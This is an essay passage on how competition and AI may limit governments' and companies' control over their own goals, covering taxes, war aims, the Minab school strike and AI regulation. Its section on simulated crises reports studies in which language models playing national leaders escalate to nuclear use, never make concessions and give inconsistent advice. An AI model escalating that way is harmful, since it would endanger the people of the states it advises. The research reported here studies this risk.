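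*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses Tilly's work to argue that modern states serve their citizens largely because states depend on them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, saying that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". In Wiblin's summary of the argument, democracy came from competitive pressure, because countries that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies.

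Some of the history fits. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education about two generations before democracy arrived.

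States that faced less danger sometimes did less for their people. Fazal describes research by Boaz Atzili, who found that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from defending their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army against his neighbours and could concentrate on enriching himself.

Military competition explains other cases less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. The Soviet Union educated its people and raised one of the world's largest armies without allowing free elections, so military competition explains mass schooling better than voting rights. Governments also had domestic reasons for building schools. Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, has argued that many states expanded primary education after civil conflict to make people more obedient.

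Pensions are hard to explain by competition alone. Retired people no longer work or fight, yet governments spend heavily on them. The promise of a pension may keep younger workers loyal, but retired people also vote, and voters can get things that don't make their state stronger, whatever their rulers hoped to gain by giving them the vote. Welfare states in rich countries also kept growing after 1945, when conquest had become rare, though rivalry with the Soviet Union gave their governments another reason to keep workers content.

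### States that do not need their citizens

AI may replace workers and soldiers, so it matters why governments came to provide schools, benefits and the vote. If they do so only because they need capable citizens, they would have no reason to continue once machines did the work and the fighting. If citizens and officials value these things for their own sake, they could keep them as long as the state could afford them and citizens had enough power to insist on them.

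Kulveit and colleagues expect that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. Six of the ten states with the highest military spending relative to GDP in SIPRI's data are major oil or gas exporters: Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, Oman and Kuwait. None is a full democracy. Some also have hostile neighbours, so oil is only part of the explanation for their military spending.

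Norway is an exception. It had universal suffrage decades before it found oil, and it has kept both its democracy and a large welfare state. This suggests institutions can outlast a change in the source of a state's revenue. But Norway still needed its citizens' work and taxes after it found oil, so it does not show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

Money may be the smaller problem. If AI made an economy ten times larger while the population and the cost of services stayed the same, a state that now spends 21 per cent of GDP on social programmes could provide them for 2.1 per cent. That is a smaller share than the world now spends on armies. A rival that spent nothing on its people would have slightly more for other purposes, but states survive today with much larger differences in how they use their resources.

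Duvenaud expects governments to restrict political freedom regardless of what benefits cost. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job to go to, many more of them could spend their days blocking roads or campaigning for a larger share of the wealth, which Duvenaud thinks a government of any party would find intolerable. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia already offer citizens generous benefits but much less political power than Norway does. AI could therefore preserve welfare while weakening the vote, leaving people dependent on whatever their rulers chose to give them.

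### Competition over taxes

States also compete for investment, partly by lowering taxes. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in the early 2020s. Over the same period, total tax revenue rose slightly, from about 33 to about 34 per cent of GDP, and social spending rose too, so governments apparently did not need high corporate rates to pay for their other aims.

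A simple example shows how both can happen. Two countries each have $1,000 billion in wages, which they tax at 30 per cent, and host $100 billion in company profits. For each percentage point by which one country's corporate tax rate exceeds the other's, $10 billion of profits move to the cheaper country. If country 1 charges t₁ per cent and country 2 charges t₂ per cent, country 1 collects, in billions of dollars,

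t₁(100 − 10(t₁ − t₂))/100.

Suppose two states each tax $100 billion of company profits at 25 per cent and collect $25 billion. If one cuts its rate to 17.5 per cent, it attracts another $75 billion of profits and collects $30.6 billion, while the other's revenue falls to $6.25 billion. The other then has to respond. Once both charge 10 per cent, neither can gain by changing its rate, but each collects only $10 billion. Each can replace the lost $15 billion by raising its tax on wages to 31.5 per cent, because workers move abroad much less easily than profits do.

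In practice, governments removed tax breaks, so lower rates applied to more profit, and they raised money through sales taxes and social insurance contributions. Competition changed who paid for the welfare state more than it changed its size. Lawmakers could still choose their goals, though they had less choice in how to pursue them.

AI could weaken this defence by turning wages into profits. Suppose half the wages in each country become company profits, leaving $500 billion in wages and $600 billion in profits. If a given tax difference still shifts the same share of profits, both countries still end up with a corporate rate of 10 per cent. With the wage tax still at 30 per cent, each country's revenue falls from $310 billion to $210 billion, even though its total income has not changed.

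The fall would be smaller if profits became harder to move, for instance if AI companies had to build data centres near their customers. The countries could also agree on a minimum rate. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals, and at that rate each country in the example would collect $240 billion. States that want to keep pursuing their other aims after AI replaces much human work may need such agreements more than they do now.

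### What national AI strategies put first

Governments rarely specify in their AI strategies which aim takes priority when two conflict. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to pursue global dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Human flourishing is listed first, but dominance is the means to all three. The action plan that followed in July, *Winning the Race*, called technological dominance a national security imperative.

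Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, also from January 2025, put more emphasis on growth and better public services. A month later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 covered science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, government and international cooperation, and set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. India organised its international AI summit in February 2026 around the themes of people, planet and progress.

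These documents allow for many goals, but a government can list welfare among its aims and still sacrifice it whenever a rival gets ahead. As with Anthropic's mission, almost anything that keeps a country at the frontier can be said to serve the stated purpose. Decisions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its goals than these documents are.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Critics objected that the chips would help a military rival. Supporters also cited security, arguing that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The US government could choose either policy, even in its most important technological rivalry, because nobody could show which would leave the country stronger.

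## Political ends and military objectives in automated war

A government that has a real choice of goals in peacetime can lose it during a war if its army's pursuit of military success decides how far the war goes and when it ends. In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave the classic account of how fighting should relate to politics, describing war as the continuation of policy by other means. He distinguished a war's purpose from the aims armies pursue within it, and wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic. Soldiers know how to fight, but the reasons for fighting and stopping come from politics.

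### Ends, objectives and targets

Suppose a country's neighbour keeps shelling a border town, and the government goes to war so that the residents can return home. Their return is the political end. To achieve it, the government gives the army a military objective, which is to push the neighbour's guns out of range. The army then chooses targets, such as a particular gun or ammunition depot.

After two weeks the army has destroyed 40 of the neighbour's 100 guns, and the neighbour offers to withdraw the rest and admit inspectors. The army could destroy another 40 within a month. But if the inspectors would make the town safe, accepting the offer would give the government what it wanted, and further fighting would kill people for nothing. A government that had gone to war to overthrow the neighbour's rulers would have reason to refuse the same offer. Neither government could decide whether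 to stop from the military position alone, because it is the same in both cases.

Clausewitz thought a government should give up a war once the effort exceeds the value of its political aim. Generals can estimate the effort, but the value is a political judgement. Clausewitz also accepted that political aims have to adapt to the available means, so a general who tells ministers that a plan is impossible may be doing his job. But if it is impossible because the general staff prepared only one plan, the staff has already made part of the ministers' choice.

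### Mobilisation plans in July 1914

Before the First World War, Germany's general staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and planned to defeat France first, because Russia would mobilise more slowly. The plan required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège and its railways within days, so Germany could hardly mobilise without invading Belgium. In 1913 the staff stopped updating its alternative plan for sending most of the army east.

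On 1 August 1914 a telegram from London suggested, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of so many men. The Kaiser held back the advance for a few hours, until a second message from London showed that there was no such offer. Wilhelm Groener, who ran the general staff's railway section, later claimed that the railways could have handled the change.

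Historians disagree about how much such plans mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules trapped the statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in July 1914* (1990) that leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that mobilising would probably mean war, and went ahead anyway. Fritz Fischer thought Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a war to make their country a world power. If Trachtenberg or Fischer is right, politicians made the main decision themselves. Moltke's answer supports the narrower claim that by 1 August the Kaiser could still decide whether to fight but could not easily choose whom.

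### Body counts in Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam to preserve a non-communist government in the South. Its commander there, William Westmoreland, set a military objective of killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the army measured its progress by counting bodies. Like other proxies, the count became less reliable once officers' careers depended on it.

During Operation Speedy Express, which began in December 1968, one US division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. An army inspector later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 per cent of those who replied thought the body count was a valid measure of progress.

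An honest body count could have shown that the enemy was losing more soldiers than it could replace, but not whether South Vietnamese villagers would support their own government after the Americans left.

### Speed, target lists and advice

Automation could displace political ends in similar ways. Suppose the cabinet in the border war meets once a week. An army that hits 20 targets a day carries out 140 strikes between meetings, but if AI helps it hit 1,000 a day, it carries out 7,000. By the next meeting, the army may have killed the only officials who could have ordered the guns to withdraw. The cabinet can still choose its ends, but it may no longer be able to achieve the one it wanted.

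The cabinet could meet more often, or order the army to pause after each phase. Slowing down the choice of targets is harder, because a gun that moves 15 minutes after firing will be gone before an hour-long review ends. An enemy's speed puts pressure on the people who approve strikes, but it seldom forces a cabinet to decide within minutes what a war is for. The main exception is a warning of incoming nuclear missiles.

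Target lists can also make a war seem less finished than it is. Suppose new software finds 200 more of the neighbour's guns, all too far away to reach the town. The share of listed guns that the army has destroyed falls from 40 per cent to 13 per cent. The town is as safe as before, but a commander who reports progress against the list now has a reason to keep fighting.

A government can also lose choices through the advice it receives. If a planning system offers ministers three ways to destroy the guns and never mentions inspectors, they can approve any of the three without knowing that they could have stopped. Ministers still have a choice when a machine only picks which gun to hit, but they begin to lose it when the target list determines how long the war lasts or when nobody presents stopping as an option.

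### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven, run by the data company Palantir, combines surveillance and intelligence data. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show what is at each place and whether it is friendly. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

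On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, though other counts are lower. The school, which had its own website by 2026, was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International, according to which the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

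Early findings from the US military's investigation into the attack on an Iranian school pointed to an American strike and a probable intelligence error, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI's role is still disputed. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* relays that report, but its headline goes further than the officials did by naming only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

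These accounts may be compatible. A person can approve a strike because an old record describes a building as part of a base, and software can bring up that record faster than anyone checks it. US forces had missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder. Officials had also reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, which gave reviewers much more to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* points out that it is unclear whether the school was among those locations.

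The case is weak evidence that machines changed the purpose of the war. The New York Times reported that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, to stop it from interfering with global commerce. A political end had therefore shaped the military objective, as Clausewitz thought it should. The failure was in checking the target, perhaps partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically focused more on Iran's missiles and on other countries than on Iran's naval sites.

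The administration's own measure of the campaign is more like those used in Vietnam. According to Democracy Now!, the administration claimed that US forces had struck 11,000 targets, but that figure does not show whether ships could sail more safely.

Legislators and voters can also review a war afterwards, but only if they know what happened. An official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators sent their findings to the regional command in April, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking for the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

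### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, but researchers have tested what models would do in a leader's place. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

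At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. Deadlines had little effect on how far Claude escalated but a large effect on how far GPT-5.2 did.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond |
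|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious until a deadline meant that waiting would lead to defeat. This resembles the pressure that mobilisation timetables put on leaders in 1914. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

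The rules of the game also help explain the results. Each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. Payne uses territory to stand for strategic advantage in general, so the game rewarded military advantage and left out the political goals that advantage was meant to serve. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 40 turns, while one of them slowly lost ground. Under the rules, that side lost, but a government that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about the territory might have been satisfied with that result.

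The 95 per cent figure covers every action that Payne ranks at or above tactical nuclear use, including threats of an all-out strike, which need not involve firing a weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a simulated accident then raised.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single recommendations instead of running whole games. They used 151 expert-written scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

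Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the repeated provocation and the choice of models.

When models advise leaders, their inconsistency may matter more than their average answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in the countries' policies. Adding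 sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models.

Jensen and colleagues also tested arms control scenarios in which a model could recommend only cooperating or refusing to cooperate. When they repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A leader who saw only the original two options would have missed the conditional cooperation that most of these answers favoured.

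Neither study compared the models with people, but Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the reported rates may not apply to current systems. The models' sensitivity to deadlines, wording and lists of options is a better reason for caution, because a government would have to test each new model for it.

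### How automation could tighten political control

Faster and more precise execution could also give governments more control over their armies. British and American diplomats signed a peace treaty in December 1814, but the news crossed the Atlantic too slowly to prevent the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later, in which hundreds of soldiers died. A government today can send an order to stop within seconds, and automated weapons could all obey it at once. The government could also program the weapons never to fire within a kilometre of a hospital, and check their records afterwards for violations.

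Better planning software might also have helped the Kaiser. Moltke objected that his staff could not redo a year's work overnight, and a system that could reschedule thousands of trains in an hour would have weakened that objection. Precise weapons can also widen the choice of ends, because a government that can destroy particular guns from a distance doesn't have to invade its neighbour to protect a town from them.

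Automation might also prevent mistakes like the one in Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for more automated checks, which could compare a target with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to recheck. But Semafor points out that automation also allows more strikes, so it could repeat a deadly error many times.

All of this gives political leaders better control over how their orders are carried out, but it does not ensure that the orders serve their ends. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers approved many of the bombing targets in North Vietnam themselves, often at Tuesday lunches. Their control over the targets did not show them whether the bombing was bringing a stable South Vietnam any closer.

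Perfect obedience also carries risks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, although the computer system rated the warning highly reliable. A machine that always followed procedure would have passed it on, leaving Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

### What states have agreed

International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapons they use. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Before UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, the Red Cross asked states to write binding rules on autonomous weapons within a year.

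They did not agree to that. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so Russia could block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. At 4.30 a.m. on 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise under which experts will work on an international instrument and report back in 2028. The decision does not mention legally binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

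A state that limited its autonomous weapons unilaterally might worry about fighting a faster enemy that had not. That is a reason to prefer a common rule, but under a consensus procedure, the countries that expect to gain most from these weapons can veto it.

States have gone further on nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the principle together.

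These are statements of policy, and other countries would find it hard to check whether a government was keeping to them. They also cover only the final decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have ten minutes to choose from a list of options that a language model had drawn up, with no time to check the model's answer by asking it the same question five times.

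## Setting goals through the rules of the market

A hearing-aid company that would go bankrupt if it alone cut its prices may survive if a law makes all its rivals cut theirs too. Some economists conclude that companies need not choose society's goals, because citizens can choose them through politics by setting the rules within which companies seek profit.

### Friedman's case for profit

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) is the classic statement of this view. Milton Friedman argued that an executive works for a company's owners and should do what they want, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. But owners can want something else. The manager of a charitable hospital, for example, should aim to serve patients.

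Friedman argued that an executive who spends company money on social aims is taxing people without their consent. If a company cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than benefits the company, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or workers through lower wages. Elected governments have courts and legislatures to control taxes, but nobody elected the executive to collect taxes. Friedman also doubted that running a company taught anyone how to fight inflation or poverty.

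Friedman expected competition to stop most executives from pursuing social goals. Shareholders could dismiss them, and customers and workers could leave for less scrupulous companies. Of people in a competitive market he wrote, "They can do good—but only at their own expense." He came close to the pessimistic view about companies but left citizens a choice through politics. He answered the objection that politics is too slow for urgent problems by saying that the people who raised it had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get their way undemocratically.

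### A charge that changes the best choice

Suppose two firms each earn 10 and pollute a river. Cleaning up costs a firm 2, and a firm that cleans alone loses another 5 to its rival. The government considers a charge of 8 on any firm that does not clean.

| What the firms do | Profits without the charge | Profits with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cleans | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Only firm 1 cleans | 3, 15 | 3, 7 |
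| Both clean | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

Without the charge, a firm earns 7 more by polluting, whatever its rival does, so neither cleans, even if the owners of both firms hate polluting the river. With the charge, a firm earns 1 more by cleaning, whatever its rival does, so both clean and each earns 8. Their managers still care only about profit, but voters have used the charge to decide what happens to the river.

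The charge has to be more than 7. At 6, both firms would pay it and go on polluting.

A firm may also be able to move somewhere without the charge and keep selling to the same customers. If moving costs 4, a firm that leaves earns 11 instead of 8. Its rival, now the only one cleaning, earns 3, so it leaves too. Each firm then earns 6, less than the 8 it earned under the charge, and both pollute. Both firms will leave whenever moving costs less than 7.

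The charge can also fail if enforcement is weak. If inspectors catch only half of all polluters, a charge of 8 costs a polluter 4 on average, and the government would have to raise it above 14 to deter them. The firms might also stop the law from passing. Each earns 2 more without the law, so each would gain by spending up to 2 to prevent it.

Citizens can set goals through the market only if their rules apply to every serious competitor, regulators can enforce those rules, and the regulated firms do not control the people who write them.

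### Shareholders who want more than profit

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that many companies should serve their shareholders. But shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Someone who would personally spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage may want the companies they own to do the same.

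Friedman could answer that companies should make the money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because a shareholder can donate a dollar as easily as a company can. His argument works less well when the harm is hard to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who spent their share of the profit on gun control might achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

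Hart and Zingales also doubt that governments can deal with every harm, because politics often works badly and lawmakers would struggle to write a regulation requiring companies to treat workers with dignity. They suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. In their model, a company earns more by choosing a dirty technology, which does damage d to other people. A shareholder who weights that damage by λ, between 0 and 1, will vote for the clean technology if λd exceeds the lost profit. If the company could earn $150 by polluting or $100 by staying clean, and the pollution would do $60 of damage, only shareholders with a λ above 5/6 would vote to stay clean.

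A takeover can override such preferences. If investors would value the clean company at $100, a bidder who cares only about money could buy it for $120, switch to the dirty technology to make it worth $150, and gain $30. Each small shareholder has reason to accept, because one refusal almost certainly won't stop the bid and the bidder may later force holdouts to sell for less. Anyone wanting to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", although they think poison pills and court rulings have made it less serious in the United States.

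Competition also limits what a vote can achieve. In the river example, suppose each polluting firm does 6 of harm. Cleaning alone costs a firm 7, so even shareholders who gave the harm full weight would vote to pollute. For people who owned equal shares of both firms, cleaning one firm would cost only 2, because 5 of the 7 goes to the other firm. Since cleaning prevents 6 of harm, they would support it if their λ were above a third. Investors who own a whole industry could therefore achieve some of what a law would. But Hart and Zingales point out that managers serving such investors could also exploit the companies' joint monopoly power without an agreement.

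Hart and Zingales dispute the common claim that competition always drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company can make 10 units, at a cost of 6 each with dirty technology or 8 each with clean. At a price of 9, it earns 30 by polluting and 10 by staying clean, so staying clean costs its shareholders 20. If competition pushes the price down to 7, polluting earns only 10 and clean production loses money, so the company can avoid polluting only by closing. Shareholders may be readier to vote for this because they would give up only 10, but their vote does not show that the company can pursue another aim and survive.

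If the company closes or loses its customers, a dirty rival may do the damage instead. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would otherwise do. The same question underlies the exceptions in AI companies' safety policies.

### Selling shares or voting them

Investors who object to what a company does, such as polluting, often sell their shares. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) compares this with keeping the shares and voting. Selling lowers the share price, which attracts buyers who don't mind the pollution, so if 10 per cent of investors sell, fewer than 10 per cent of firms become clean. Consumer boycotts have the same weakness, because lower prices attract other customers.

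A vote can do more because it costs a small investor little. Suppose cleaning up would cost a company $50 million and prevent $60 million of damage. Someone who owns a ten-millionth of the shares would lose $5. If their vote decided the matter, society would be $10 million better off, so even very slight concern for other people would justify voting yes. Shareholders in the 2017 model were harder to persuade because Hart and Zingales assumed that each felt responsible for the damage only in proportion to their stake in the company.

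In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) showed that shareholder voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares achieves it only if everybody is significantly so. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither generally achieves the best outcome.

*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including some pressure for actions that may lower a company's market value. But other shareholders cannot outvote someone who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Outside shareholders also have little control over Anthropic or OpenAI, so those who want more caution would mostly have to persuade the people in control or sell their shares.

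### Rules that reach every rival

Governments that compete for investment may weaken their rules to attract it, as many have cut corporate tax rates. Studies of this "race to the bottom" give mixed results. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, David Konisky (2007) examined how strictly US states enforced federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but they did not show the pattern a race to the bottom would require, in which states follow their rivals when they relax enforcement but not when they tighten it.

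Labour standards give more cause for concern. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, found that countries tended to lower their standards when others did. The pattern was stronger in enforcement than in the laws themselves. A government can keep a strict law to satisfy voters while quietly inspecting fewer factories.

Large markets can raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers then supported stricter limits in Europe, where some of their rivals were less prepared.

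The pull depends on what the rule covers. If the river charge applied to every product sold in a country, rather than every product made there, a firm could not escape it by moving its factory. A firm that made more than 2 of its 10 in profit in that country would rather clean up than stop selling there. But a government can inspect a car's exhaust at the border much more easily than it can inspect the foreign factory that made the car.

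The Montreal Protocol of 1987 solved this problem for one group of products. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty restricted members' trade in CFCs with non-member countries, so producers had little to gain by moving to those countries. Poorer countries had more time to comply and later received money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

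Conditions for limiting CFCs were unusually good. A few large companies made most of them, and these companies could hope to sell the substitutes. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of all CFCs, came to support international limits partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate only its own producers. Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the US government expected the country to gain far more than it spent even if no other country acted, so the United States did not face the problem of a firm that loses by cleaning up alone.

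Enforcement still failed for a time. In 2018 scientists reported, based on independent measurements of the air, that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen even though governments reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Who writes the rules

Friedman wanted companies to stay within the rules of the game, but a company can make money by getting the rules changed. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, a talk based on his work with Hart, Zingales (2019) asked whether the investor Carl Icahn should refrain from lobbying even if that reduced the value of his investments. If companies should do anything legal that raises profit, he should lobby. Citizens would then be setting goals for companies while those companies paid to change them.

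George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. A rule that costs each firm millions may benefit each citizen by only a few dollars, so the firms have much more reason to organise.

However, in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little connection between which side had more resources and which side won. Most attempts to change policy failed. This makes it hard for companies to weaken existing rules, but also hard for anyone to impose new ones on them. Earlier lobbying may also have shaped the existing rules.

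Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet earned an average return of over 130 per cent. For example, if a policy is worth $1 billion to a company, spending $1 million to raise its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points brings in $2.3 million on average. Citizens may therefore win most contests with companies and still face constant pressure from them. That pressure will be harder to resist if AI makes governments less dependent on citizens.

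### Europe's delayed AI rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters abroad. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

Other parts of the Act will take longer. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, rules for one group of high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027. This group includes systems that screen job applicants for employers. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

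Competition was part of the reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, but considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly gained time. Another reason was that companies needed technical standards to show that they were complying, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

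ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Omnibus also expanded EU restrictions on AI that produces non-consensual sexual deepfakes or images of child sexual abuse. European lawmakers evidently kept some freedom to restrict AI while worrying about competitors, although banning sexual deepfakes costs the industry much less than delaying a powerful model would.

### American rules

By late 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump had encouraged companies to police themselves while promoting rapid development to stay ahead of China. In this case, competition with China limits how far the US government will restrict competition between AI companies.

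California, New York and Illinois have instead passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This looks more like Vogel's upward pull than a race to the bottom. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

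The laws are fairly modest. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Damage to a company's reputation could cost more than the fine, but the fine by itself would not outweigh the gain from releasing a profitable model early.

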